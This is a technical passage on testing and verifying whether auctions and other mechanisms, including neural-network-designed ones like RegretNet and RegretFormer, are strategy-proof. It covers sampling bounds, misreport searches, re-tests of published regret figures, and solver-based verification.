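Checking only a grid of bids can miss a profitable one, because utility can jump between grid points. In a first-price auction, for example, a bidder goes from losing to winning when she raises her bid from just below her rival's to just above it. Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with a bidder whose value is 1 and a grid of bids at 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. If the sampled rivals bid 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best bid on the grid is 1/2, which gains her 0.25 on average. The best bid overall gains 0.3, so the grid misses only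 0.05. If the rivals' bids all lie between 0.775 and 0.85, no bid on the grid gains her anything, but a bid just over 0.85 gains almost 0.15.

The grid therefore works if the jumps are spread out. Balcan and colleagues call a set of N utility functions *(w, k)-dispersed* if at most k of them jump within a distance w of any report. This holds with high probability if the density of each bidder's value is at most κ, so that no small range of values is too likely. For example, if 10,000 rival values are uniform between 0 and 1, an interval of width 0.01 contains about 100 of them, so shifting a bid by 0.01 changes the winner at only about 1% of the profiles.

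They also need to limit the apparent gains that arise by luck, so they use the *pseudo-dimension*, which measures how flexibly a family of functions can fit a sample. Suppose each of several profiles is given a target utility. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of profiles for which, with suitable targets, every possible pattern of targets met and missed results from some choice of type and report.

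For one bidder in a first-price auction, the pseudo-dimension is 2. To see why three profiles with different top rival bids are too many, suppose the target at the profile with the highest rival bid is positive. The bidder can hit that target only by winning there, which means she wins at all three profiles and gets the same utility v − r at each. If she also hits the first of the other two targets and misses the second, the first must be lower than the second. The reverse pattern requires the second to be lower, so at least one of the two patterns is impossible. A similar argument covers targets that are not positive.

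Putting the parts together, with probability at least 1 − 2δ the true interim gain of every type exceeds the estimate by at most

4Lw + 8k/N + 2√((2d/N) ln(eN/d)) + 2√(ln(2n/δ)/(2N)).

Here n is the number of bidders, d is the pseudo-dimension and L is the maximum rate at which utility can change between jumps. The terms with w and k account for what the grid may have missed, and the terms with square roots account for sampling error. For the first-price auction, the total margin shrinks in proportion to (n + 1/κ)/√N, apart from logarithmic factors. A more concentrated distribution of values requires a finer grid but does not worsen this rate.

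The guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. With two bidders, 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the square-root terms alone come to 0.15. By comparison, the quantity to be estimated is only 1/4 when values are uniform. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, prove a similar result with larger constants, which raise these terms to 0.31. With those constants, reducing the terms to 0.01 would take about 15 million samples.

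A tester who uses the structure of a particular auction can do much better. In a two-bidder first-price auction, a bidder with value v who bids r gains F(r)(v − r) on average, where F(r) is the probability that her rival's value is below r. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, 10,000 samples are enough to estimate F at every r at once to within 0.014, with 95% confidence. The estimated gain from any bid up to v is then also accurate to within 0.014. The general method, however, applies to many auctions for which no such shortcut is known.

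The number of samples needed rises quickly with the number of items. In a first-price auction of ℓ items with bids on bundles, (n + 1)^(2ℓ)√ℓ replaces n in the error rate. With two bidders, this factor is about 115 for two items and 1,260 for three, and the number of samples has to rise with the square of the factor. The grid also has to cover a value for every bundle.

Pieroth and Sandholm extend the method to bidders who do not report truthfully. The tester samples the rivals' bids instead of their types and checks whether a bidder could gain by changing her strategy. The bids must change neither too fast nor too slowly as values change, so the method does not cover a bidder who submits the same bid for a range of values, for instance because of a budget limit.

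Pieroth and Sandholm also allow types to be correlated. A bidder's type then carries information about her rivals, so the tester can no longer combine any type with any sampled rival. They group similar types and treat every type in a group as if it faced the same distribution of rivals. This adds an error that depends on how much the distribution varies within the group, and the result limits only a bidder's average gain from misreporting across her types, not the largest gain for any one type. Balcan and colleagues had published a similar result for correlated types, but retracted it after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out that the proof did not allow for a bidder choosing a different misreport for each type.

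### Testing a mechanism trained on samples

The margins above assume that the tester chose the mechanism before drawing the sample. A designer who measures a trained network's regret on its training profiles violates this assumption, because training adjusted the network to have low regret at those profiles.

Dütting and colleagues address this with a *generalisation bound*, which holds for every network of a given size at once and therefore for whichever one training selects. It concerns ex post regret averaged over all types, whereas Balcan and colleagues estimate the interim gain of the worst type. With L training profiles, the true average regret exceeds the average on those profiles by at most

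2Δ + C√(ln(1/δ)/L),

with probability at least 1 − δ. C is a constant, and Δ measures how many substantially different auctions the network could represent. For a network with R hidden layers, K nodes per layer, D adjustable parameters with total absolute size at most W, n bidders and m items with additive values, Δ is at most of the order of

√(R D ln(LW max(K, mn))/L).

This margin goes to zero as L grows, so low regret on enough training profiles carries over to new ones. But it is too large to be useful for the networks that Dütting and colleagues trained. With two bidders, two items and two hidden layers of 100 nodes in each of its two parts, RegretNet has about 22,000 parameters. The margin for 640,000 training profiles would be above 2 even if the unspecified constant in the formula were 1. The theorem assumes that no bundle is worth more than 1, so regret could not be that large.

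Testing the finished network on fresh profiles avoids the problem, because the network was not trained on them. Dütting and colleagues did this with 10,000 test profiles. The ordinary margins for a mean then apply, but they must be slightly wider if the designer tests several networks on the same profiles and keeps the best. For ten networks, Hoeffding's margin with 10,000 profiles rises from 0.012 to 0.016.

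### Rejecting auctions with high predicted regret

A designer can also use fresh profiles to decide which auctions to go through with. Lotan and colleagues train a second model to predict, from the bids alone, the highest regret of any bidder. The prediction may be wrong, so they correct it using K auctions that played no part in training and for which they know the true values:

1. For each of these auctions, subtract the predicted regret from the actual regret. The result is the prediction error.
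2. Sort the errors from lowest to highest and let q be the one in position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up.
3. Accept a new auction only if its predicted regret is at most ℓ − q, where ℓ is the highest regret the auctioneer is willing to allow.

With K = 10,000 and α = 0.01, q is the 9,901st error. If q were 0.008 and the auctioneer wanted regret of at most 0.025, she would accept auctions with a predicted regret of up to 0.017.

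The guarantee holds because the rule accepts an auction whose actual regret is above ℓ only if the prediction was too low by more than q. The new auction comes from the same distribution as the K earlier ones, so its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The probability that its error exceeds q is therefore at most α. This method, known as *conformal prediction*, works for any distribution and any prediction model, although a poor model leads to more rejections.

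Lotan and colleagues applied the rule to three RegretNet auctions, with α = 0.01 and 10,000 test profiles each.

| Bidders and items | Highest regret before | Limit requested | Highest regret among accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 89.2% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.164 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 94.4% |
| 3 and 5 | 0.121 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 93.4% |

Average revenue fell from 0.93 to 0.92 in the smallest auction and from 2.93 to 2.67 in the largest.

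The proof bounds the share of all auctions that are both accepted by the rule and have excessive regret. Lotan and colleagues also describe it as a bound on the share of accepted auctions that have excessive regret, which is a stronger claim. The difference is slight when the rule accepts 89% of auctions, because at most 1.1% of those can have excessive regret. If the rule accepted only 2%, up to half of them could.

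The rule may also create a new reason to lie. It uses the bids to decide whether to accept an auction, and a bidder in a rejected auction gets nothing. A truthful bidder whose auction is rejected would therefore gain from any misreport that got the auction accepted and won her something for less than it was worth to her. Lotan and colleagues control only the network's own regret, which does not include this gain.

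### When the real profiles follow another distribution

Every figure so far describes profiles from the distribution that the tester sampled. Under a different distribution, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can differ by at most the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. This follows from a standard inequality that Pieroth and Sandholm use for correlated types.

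Suppose a mechanism has a mean regret of 0.001 under the prior, but 5% of real profiles come from another population. The distance is then at most 0.05, so the inequality guarantees only that mean regret on real profiles is at most 0.051. Small differences for each bidder also add up. If there are ten independent bidders and each one's distribution differs from the assumed one by 0.01, the distance between the profile distributions can be almost 0.10.

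The inequality guarantees nothing if real bidders choose round numbers. A continuous prior gives zero probability to profiles in which every value is a whole number of dollars, so the distance is 1. Such profiles can matter a great deal, since a bidder could push the price to zero in the bond auction in which all the rivals offered exactly $100.

Collecting real data does not fully solve this, because past bids may not be truthful. If two bidders with uniform values between 0 and 1 bid half their values in earlier first-price auctions, a tester who treats their bids as values will conclude that values are uniform between 0 and 0.5. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that bidders may manipulate the data to influence the mechanism the seller learns from it.

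### When other participants misreport

The test also assumes that all participants but one report truthfully. This is enough for exact strategy-proofness, since any lie the others tell is the honest report of some other type. Curry and colleagues apply the same reasoning to low average regret, but it is weaker there, because profiles that are rare when everyone is honest may become common when some people lie.

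In the occasional first-price auction, for example, average regret is 0.005 when both bidders are truthful, because the losing bid is rarely below 0.01. If one bidder always bids zero, the other always pays her own bid, although any positive bid would win. Her average regret from bidding truthfully is then 0.5, a hundred times the test result.

Some guarantees can hold even when other participants lie. *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (2026) constructs a mechanism for a given distribution of types and proves that in a large enough market, nobody can gain more than ε by misreporting, provided the frequencies of reports are close to that distribution. The guarantee would not apply if many participants lied in the same direction and shifted those frequencies.

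### Exceptions too rare to sample

Even if the prior is right and everyone else is truthful, a sample cannot establish exact strategy-proofness over a continuous range of types. Suppose a second-price auction charges the winner her own bid whenever the losing bid is between 0.5 and 0.500001. With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, this happens at one profile in a million. A test of 10,000 profiles would miss it 99% of the time, although a bidder who values the item at 1 could then gain almost 0.5 by lowering her bid. If the exception applied only to a losing bid of exactly 0.5, a random sample would almost surely miss it.

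For this reason, Balcan and colleagues do not try to estimate worst-case regret from samples. Ruling out such exceptions requires an argument that covers every profile. For instance, *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports learned single-item auctions that were fully verified to be strategy-proof.

### Checking every profile

If the number of types is small, the tester can check every profile instead of sampling. With three voters and three candidates, there are 216 profiles, and each voter has five possible misreports at each one. A complete check takes 3,240 comparisons, and a mechanism that passes them all is strategy-proof whatever the distribution of types. With five voters and four candidates, the check takes about 900 million comparisons, which is still feasible.

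The number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of voters, but if a rule treats all voters alike, the tester only needs to know how many voters hold each order. For 100 voters and three candidates, this leaves about 97 million tallies to check instead of 6¹⁰⁰ profiles. With four candidates, there are more than 10²⁴ tallies, which is too many to check completely without further shortcuts.

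Rounding continuous values makes the number of possible profiles finite, but a guarantee for the rounded values does not carry over to the original ones. Dütting and colleagues tried this for an auction with two bidders and three items, allowing five levels for each value. That gives 15,625 profiles and almost four million conditions for strategy-proofness. A solver took 69 hours to find the highest-revenue mechanism that met all of them. When Dütting and colleagues drew continuous values and rounded each one to the nearest level, the mechanism had an average regret of 0.019, and it sometimes charged bidders more than their items were worth to them. RegretNet's estimated regret in the same setting was below 0.001.

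## Searching for the misreport that pays most

The margins in the previous section assumed a search that always finds the best misreport. Real searches try a limited number of misreports, so the largest gain they find at a type profile is only a lower bound on regret there. Any misreport that raises a bidder's utility shows that the mechanism is not strategy-proof, and anyone can confirm the gain by running the mechanism once with the true report and once with the false one. If the search finds no such misreport, one may still exist among those it didn't try.

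### A hidden window

In this example, two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1 take part in a second-price auction with one extra rule. If exactly one bid lies between 0.500 and 0.501, that bidder wins and pays nothing.

Suppose the values are 0.8 and 0.3. If both bid truthfully, the first bidder wins and pays 0.3, for a utility of 0.5. A bid of 0.5005 would win her the item for free and raise her utility to 0.8. The second bidder could make the same bid and get 0.3 instead of nothing. Each can gain 0.3, the lower of the two values, and this holds in general unless one of the values is already in the window. The auction is manipulable at about 99.9% of profiles, and each bidder's average regret is about 1/3.

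A tester now tries 100 uniformly random misreports for each bidder. Only a misreport in the window helps, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing there. All 200 misreports for a profile miss with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Over many profiles, the tester would measure a survival rate of about 82% when the true rate is about 0.1%, and an average regret of about 0.03, a tenth of the true figure. Testing more profiles would make these estimates more precise but would not remove their bias. The tester would need about 3,000 random misreports to find a particular bidder's best lie 95% of the time.

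An evenly spaced grid of 100 bids from 0.005 to 0.995 would do even worse. None of these bids is in the window, so the test would find no profitable misreport at any profile. A grid with steps of 0.0005 would always include a bid in the window. A gradient search, which improves the bid in small steps as RegretNet's training does, would not help, because a small change in a bid usually affects neither the winner nor the price. The gradient is then zero, and the search stays where it started.

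When a single number describes each participant, payments can make an allocation rule strategy-proof only if raising a bid never reduces what the bidder gets. In *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, Milionis and Pires (2026) proved that a tester who wants to catch a single violation of this condition anywhere needs on the order of 2ⁿ runs of the mechanism, even if each of the n bidders has only two possible bids.

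A rule is *ε-far* from truthful if a designer would have to change its outcome at a share of at least ε of all bid profiles to make it truthful. To detect such a rule, each run of the test picks a bidder at random, fixes random bids for everyone else, and compares what the bidder gets from two of her own possible bids. The test never rejects a truthful rule, and the number of runs it needs is proportional to n log(m)/ε, where n is the number of bidders and m is the number of bid levels. With ten bidders, 1,000 levels and ε = 1%, it needs about 10,000 runs, although there are 10³⁰ bid profiles.

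A mechanism can be close to truthful in this sense and still be manipulable almost everywhere. A designer could make the window auction truthful by changing the outcome at only the 0.2% of bid profiles with exactly one bid in the window.

### The cost of searching over many items

In an auction of several items, a bidder can misreport the value of each one separately, so the number of possible reports grows exponentially with the number of items. A grid with 1,000 levels per item has a million possible reports for two items and 10³⁰ for ten. Random search also becomes less effective as items are added. If a misreport benefits the bidder only when each reported value falls in a particular tenth of its range, a uniformly random report succeeds 1 time in 100 with two items and 1 time in 10 billion with ten.

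A gradient search adjusts all the values at once, so the number of calculations per step grows much more slowly with the number of items. It works only when the mechanism's outcome changes smoothly with the bids, as a neural network's does. It can stop at a peak that isn't the highest, so testers repeat it from many random starting points. The standard test of RegretNet uses 1,000 starts of 2,000 steps each. With three bidders and 10,000 profiles, that comes to 60 billion steps.

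### Re-testing learned auctions

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You and colleagues, January 2026) checks whether the searches behind published results were thorough enough. It re-tests RegretNet and three successors, ALGnet, RegretFormer and CITransNet, on 10,000 profiles per setting. ALGnet treats training as a game between the auctioneer and a second network that produces misreports. RegretFormer uses attention layers, borrowed from language models, and CITransNet also takes in background information about the bidders and items. The standard tests of these networks all use gradient search, but with very different settings.

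| Network | Starting points | Steps per start | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 |

You et al. then tested three of the networks with one another's settings. Each auction had three bidders and ten items, with each bidder's value for each item drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives the average regret found.

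| Network tested | RegretNet's settings | ALGnet's settings | RegretFormer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

Each row contains three estimates of the same quantity. A search can only underestimate regret, so the highest estimate is the most accurate, apart from sampling error. With ALGnet's settings, the search found the least regret in the first two networks, but in RegretFormer it found 28 times as much as with RegretFormer's own settings. A tester therefore can't rely on one setting for every network.

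For ALGnet, the main problem was stopping the search too early. With 300 starts, average regret was 0.00014 after 100 steps, 0.00156 after the standard 300 steps and 0.00467 after 2,000. Raising the number of starts to 1,000 added only 0.00011. But with five bidders, a search with 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps took 217 hours.

A much smaller calculation can show that an estimate of regret is too low. For each item in turn, the tester tries 1,000 possible values for that item and reports the other nine truthfully. This takes 10,000 reports per bidder instead of 10³⁰. The bidder could make any of these reports, so her largest gain from them is a lower limit on her regret. For ALGnet with three bidders, this limit averaged 0.00217, which is higher than the 0.00156 from the network's own test because that test missed profitable lies about a single item.

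The item-by-item results also provide good starting points for a gradient search. You et al. combined the best value for each item into one report, added the ten reports that each misstate one item, and searched from these 11 starts. For RegretFormer, they added 240 randomised starts. On ALGnet with five bidders, the guided search found an average regret of 0.00525 in 1.2 hours, compared with 0.00524 for the 217-hour search. With two bidders and two items, where an exhaustive search is feasible, the guided search found 0.00071 and the exhaustive search found 0.00072.

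The guided search can still miss profitable lies. If a bidder can gain only by misstating two items together, no lie about a single item helps, so the lower limit is zero and all 11 starts are the truthful report.

For three bidders and ten items, the guided search gave these results:

| Network | Regret in original test | Regret in guided search | Revenue if bids are truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
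| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.00517 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretNet's estimated regret did not change, ALGnet's tripled and RegretFormer's rose about 71-fold. CITransNet's rose from 0.00024 to 0.00482 in an auction of the same size with a different distribution of values. The underestimates were generally smaller in auctions with fewer items, but the estimated regret of one version of RegretFormer with two bidders and two items still rose from 0.00004 to 0.018.

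### What the re-test implies for revenue

*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) introduced the RegretFormer network and compared it with exactly strategy-proof auctions. For three bidders and ten items, the best of these auctions sells each item separately and earns 5.31. RegretFormer's revenue of 6.18 therefore looks like a 16% improvement.

That figure holds only if bidders are truthful, which is unlikely when they can gain so much by lying. Together, the ten items are worth 7.5 on average to the bidders who value them most. Revenue of 6.18 therefore leaves at most 1.32 for the three bidders, or 0.44 each. If the regret of 0.3658 is an average per bidder, as is usual in this literature, a bidder could raise her utility by more than 80% by lying. The seller's actual revenue would depend on how bidders responded and could be higher or lower than 5.31.

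The results for the other two networks worsen much less in the re-test. RegretNet and ALGnet each earn about 0.23 more than the strategy-proof auction, and their regret per bidder is still below 0.005. Their advantage looks real unless a better search finds much larger gains from misreporting.

Ivanov and colleagues worried that RegretFormer might earn more only because the search for misreports against it was worse, so that its regret was underestimated. To check, they tried misreports found for one network on another. With three bidders and ten items, misreports found for two other networks gained 0.00178 on average against RegretFormer, less than the 0.00222 from misreports found for RegretFormer itself, so they saw no evidence of underestimation. Passing this check is weak evidence, though, because the best misreport against one network may be useless against another. When they trained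 the networks on auctions of several sizes, the same check showed that a different network's regret had been badly underestimated.

Training can worsen the underestimation of gains from misreporting. It penalises only the gains that the training search finds, so a network can lower the penalty either by removing profitable misreports or by making them harder to find. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026), a study of people who bid through automated agents, treats this underestimation as a known problem and calibrates estimates against it.

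### Course allocation

Course allocation mechanisms like Wharton's are strategy-proof in the large, but this is little assurance for an actual school because the formal guarantee requires many more students than possible types, and each type is a ranking of all possible schedules. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, therefore searched directly for misreports that would benefit a student, using real preference data from three business schools.

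The mechanism gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money and looks for course prices at which no course is overfull. The search starts from a student's true report and works as follows:

1. Multiply or divide the weight she gives to one course by a fixed factor, and do this for every course in turn.
2. Run the mechanism five times for each change to estimate her average utility.
3. Keep the best change and repeat until nothing helps.

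The search used four factors, from 2 to 16,000. It was practical only because the same team developed a much faster algorithm for computing the allocation.

Because the mechanism is partly random, an apparent gain over five runs may be luck. A misreport found this way proves a violation only if the gain persists in further runs. Budish and colleagues re-ran each promising misreport up to 100 times, discarded those whose gains were not statistically significant, and kept the rest only if their gains were significant again in 100 new runs.

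At one school, with about 500 students, the search found a lie that the team had not foreseen in over a year of work. In their simplified example, Alice and Bob both want the last place in a computing course. Alice wants independent research even more, and it has unlimited places and a price of zero. If Bob doesn't get computing, he will take a cheap economics course that is already full. The algorithm can adjust budgets slightly to prevent overfilling, so it lets Bob outbid Alice for computing.

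Under an existing rule, no adjustment could leave a student envying someone with a worse lottery number. Alice does not envy Bob, because she prefers her research units to computing. But if she claims to prefer computing, she appears to envy him. Whenever she has the better lottery number, the rule then blocks the adjustment and she has a better chance of the computing place. She loses nothing, because the research units are always available.

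The team tightened the rule by also checking whether a student would prefer the other student's schedule with free courses added. The table shows the results at this school when the student knows everyone's preferences but not the random budgets.

| Mechanism | Profitable lies found | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| No envy rule | 21 | 13.5% |
| Original envy rule | 15 | 8.5% |
| Tightened envy rule | 1 | 0.02% |
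| Harvard Business School's mechanism | 107 | 23.5% |

The last row checks whether the search can find profitable lies where they exist. Earlier research had shown that the Harvard mechanism is manipulable, and the search found at least 63 profitable lies in it at every school. The result for the tightened rule, at most one profitable lie per test, is therefore more informative. The search still covers only simple changes to course weights, and it treats students' submitted preferences as their true ones. Two members of the team are founding directors of the company that sells the system.

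### Live advertising auctions

An advertiser usually cannot see the auction's code, so she can only change her bids and watch what she wins and pays. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (Lahaie, Munoz Medina and colleagues, 2018) presents tests for this situation. The tests are also meant to detect something a single auction does not reveal: the seller may use today's bids to set tomorrow's *reserve price*, the minimum the seller will accept. A high bid can then cost the advertiser money later, even if each auction is second-price.

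They found that several intuitive experiments give misleading results. One is to add a fixed amount to every bid and see whether the reserve rises. Suppose an advertiser without rivals bids $1 half the time and $3 half the time. The seller chooses a reserve of $3, which earns $1.50 on average, over a reserve of $1, which earns $1. If the advertiser adds $1.50 to every bid, the bids become $2.50 and $4.50. A reserve of $2.50 now earns $2.50 and a reserve of $4.50 earns $2.25, so the reserve falls to $2.50 even though every bid rose. Multiplying every bid by the same factor avoids this paradox, because the best reserve is multiplied by that factor too.

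Randomly choosing which auctions get a changed bid can also fail. If the seller calculates one reserve from all of an advertiser's bids on a website, the changed and unchanged bids on that site face the same reserve, so comparing them can't show how bids affect it. The random assignment has to use the same groups that the seller uses to set reserves. Lahaie and colleagues validated their tests on real auction data, and showed that a buyer can measure both kinds of incentive even if she sees only what she paid. *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* later combined two bid experiments on the same traffic, and detected first-price and second-price auctions with changing reserves on a major ad exchange.

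Tests of this kind cost money because every experimental bid is a real one. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka, 2019) reduces this cost by choosing bids adaptively. At each stage, the advertiser bids her true value in one group of auctions and tries other bids in the rest. The algorithm gives priority to bids that have earned the most so far, with a bonus for those it has tried less often, so it soon drops the clearly bad ones. In simulations, it performed better than choosing bids at random. The method estimates an average gain against unknown rivals and assumes that competition does not change during the test.

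A platform that can run its own auction offline can test misreports with less effort. *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) tested whether an advertisement that qualifies for the final stage would still qualify with a higher bid. It sampled 1,000 auctions and multiplied each advertiser's bid by ten factors from 0.2 to 2. For an advertiser who bids $1, the tested bids are 20 cents apart, so the test would miss a flaw that occurs only for bids between $1.05 and $1.15.

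### Learned manipulation of votes

A voter who ranks six candidates has 720 possible ballots, so a computer given the other voters' ballots can try all 720. A real voter may know only the results of an opinion poll. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically with such partial information. They tested the networks under eight voting methods, with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates, and compared them with an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot.

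The networks easily learned to exploit the Borda rule. They gained little under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, although the ideal manipulator gained a good deal. A test that relied on the networks alone would therefore have made instant runoff look safer against a well-informed voter than it is. As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator gained more, but the networks achieved a smaller share of those gains. The approach becomes infeasible with more than six candidates.

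These results also measure how hard it is for a voter with limited information to profit from lying, which an exhaustive search does not. By that standard, the most resistant methods overall were Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and a related method called Split Cycle.

In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) trained two networks together, one that chooses the winner and one that casts each voter's ballot strategically to maximise that voter's own utility. The voting rule adapts to the misreports the second network finds, but as with RegretFormer, resistance to the training adversary does not guarantee resistance to a stronger one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests measuring how often attacks succeed when a limited number of voters change their ballots together, which extends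 the test beyond a single misreporting voter.

### What a test report should disclose

A reader cannot interpret a statement such as "average regret was 0.001" without knowing how the tester looked for regret. A useful report would include:

- The prior or dataset that supplied the type profiles, and the scale of utilities.
- The number of independent profiles, and whether the designer also used them to train or choose the mechanism.
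- The search method and its budget, including the number of starts, steps and step size. The report should also give the result for a smaller budget. ALGnet's regret was still rising steeply at 300 steps, which would have warned readers that the search was too short.
- The tolerance, meaning the largest gain that the test still counts as a pass. For a randomised mechanism, the report should also say how many fresh runs confirmed each gain.
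- The worst case found, with the full type profile and the misreport, so that others can reproduce it. An average can conceal it.

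## Proving and restoring exact strategy-proofness

Proofs can account for misreports that a search might miss, but some cover more type profiles than others. A *certificate* puts an upper limit on a participant's regret at one type profile, whatever misreport she tries. Full verification covers every profile. Some mechanisms, such as the second-price auction, need no checking because their structure rules out any gain from lying. A designer can sometimes convert a near-truthful mechanism into a truthful one, usually with some loss of revenue.

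### Certifying regret at one profile

Finding a bidder's best misreport at a given profile is a maximisation problem, and for some neural networks a solver can find the exact maximum. Curry and colleagues began this line of work in 2020 with small versions of RegretNet. Most nodes in such a network take a weighted sum a of their inputs and output max(0, a). If a is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output y satisfies four linear conditions:

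y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ ud, y ≤ a − l(1 − d),

where d is either 0 or 1. Setting d = 1 forces y = a, and setting d = 0 forces y = 0. With one such variable for each node, the whole network becomes an *integer program*, a standard type of problem for which solvers can prove that no better solution exists. The maximum utility from any report, minus the utility from honesty, is the bidder's *certified regret* at that profile.

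Some parts of RegretNet do not fit this format. Curry and colleagues replaced the softmax with a similar piecewise-linear function. RegretNet also computes a payment by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the bid, which makes the program much harder to solve. One version of the network kept this multiplication, and another replaced it with a training penalty for overcharging. The second version still charged honest bidders more than their items were worth at about 5% of profiles, though by tiny amounts.

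Average regret from gradient search was between 53% and 84% of average certified regret, depending on the network. For example, the search found an average regret of 0.009 for one bidder in a two-bidder, two-item auction, while the solver found 0.014. The two averages came from different random profiles, so sampling accounts for some of the difference.

With one bidder and two items, the average solving time ranged from 0.03 seconds for a network without the multiplication to 26 seconds for one with it. With two bidders and three items, the average was 161 seconds even without the multiplication. At that speed, certifying both bidders at 10,000 profiles would take more than a month on one machine.

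Certificates remove the error from an imperfect search, but not the error from sampling profiles. The average of 0.014 came from 1,000 profiles, with a standard deviation of 0.016. With 95% confidence, the variance-based bound from earlier shows only that the true mean is below 0.033. A few profiles had a regret of about 0.1, and untested profiles could have higher regret.

### Verifying every profile of a single-item auction

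In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (October 2026), Guo, Liu and Conitzer went further and verified entire single-item auctions, including auctions for bidders with correlated values.

With a single item, it is enough to check that the rule for picking the winner is *monotone*, meaning that a winning bidder who raises her bid still wins. For any fixed bids by the others, there is a cut-off above which she wins and below which she loses. If the winner pays the cut-off, her bid has no effect on her price, and bidding truthfully is best for the same reason as in a second-price auction.

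Roger Myerson found the revenue-maximising auction for independent values in 1981. It converts each bid x into a *virtual valuation*,

x − (1 − F(x))/f(x),

where F(x) is the probability that the bidder's value is below x and f is its density. The item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual valuation, unless they are all negative. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the formula gives 2x − 1, so the seller rejects bids below 1/2. When values are correlated, however, a higher bid from one bidder also changes what the seller should infer about the others. It can raise a rival's virtual valuation by more than the bidder's own, so that she loses by bidding more.

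Guo and colleagues start from a greedy rule of this kind, which gives the item to the bidder whose win adds most to expected revenue. The rule's revenue is an upper limit for any deterministic strategy-proof auction that never charges a winner more than her bid, but the rule is usually not monotone. They train a network with two layers of 20 nodes to imitate it. A network this small copies the rule's broad pattern and tends to smooth over small violations of monotonicity.

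To verify the result, a solver searches for a bidder who wins with one bid and loses with a higher one. The rivals' bids are also variables in this search, whereas a certificate for one profile holds them fixed. The solver runs a separate program for each bidder and each way she could lose, either to a particular rival or because the item goes unsold, which makes 25 programs for five bidders. If none of them finds a violation, the rule is monotone at every profile.

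If the solver finds a violation, it returns the bids where the violation occurs, and the designer can train the network further with a penalty for violations at those bids. If violations remain after this training, a repair step guarantees monotonicity while the auction runs. Like Liu and colleagues' fix for rules written by language models, this step sells the item to the provisional winner only if her bid is above the threshold above which she always wins. An integer program finds that threshold over a continuous range of bids, instead of testing bids in small steps.

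Finally, the auctioneer can raise the winner's price to the level that earns the most on average given the rivals' bids. This creates no reason to lie, because the price still does not depend on the winner's own bid.

The table shows how far average revenue fell short of the upper limit. The two-bidder column covers 17 distributions, and the others cover 10 each.

| Strategy-proof auction | 2 bidders | 3 bidders | 5 bidders |
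|---|---|---|---|
| Verified imitation of the greedy rule | 0.26% | 0.36% | 0.87% |
| Verified RegretNet | 2.7% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Second-price auction with the best reserve | 4.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% |

To make RegretNet verifiable, Guo and colleagues kept only the part that chooses the winner and charged cut-off prices. Their comparison with RegretNet somewhat favours their own method, which needs the exact distribution of values, while RegretNet needs only samples. They also trained RegretNet for the same number of steps as their own method, although it has two larger networks to train.

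For most distributions, retraining from a new random start was enough to produce a monotone rule. The repair mattered for distributions built to mislead the greedy rule. In 100 attempts on one of these, the best network that was monotone without extra training or repair earned 0.452, and the best one with both earned 0.463, against an upper limit of 0.468.

This method requires each bidder to be described by a single number. It also works for several identical items if each bidder wants only one. When the items differ, truthfulness is a condition on whole bundles and their prices, so checking for a single cut-off is not enough.

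### Verifying rules for placing a facility

Verification is also possible without payments. *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (Rogowski and Dziubiński, 2026) studies how to place a facility on a road network when each person wants it close to her location. The rule may choose the place by lottery. Its *approximation ratio* is the largest value, over all sets of locations, of the expected total distance divided by the smallest possible total.

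They divide the possible sets of reports into regions. Within each region, the rule mixes simple deterministic rules, such as "use person 1's location", with probabilities that change linearly with the reports. The expected distances are then quadratic functions of the locations, so truthfulness can be checked with a finite number of tests of whether a quadratic function is ever negative on a region. The verifier uses exact arithmetic, so rounding cannot hide a violation, and it either proves truthfulness for all locations or returns a counterexample.

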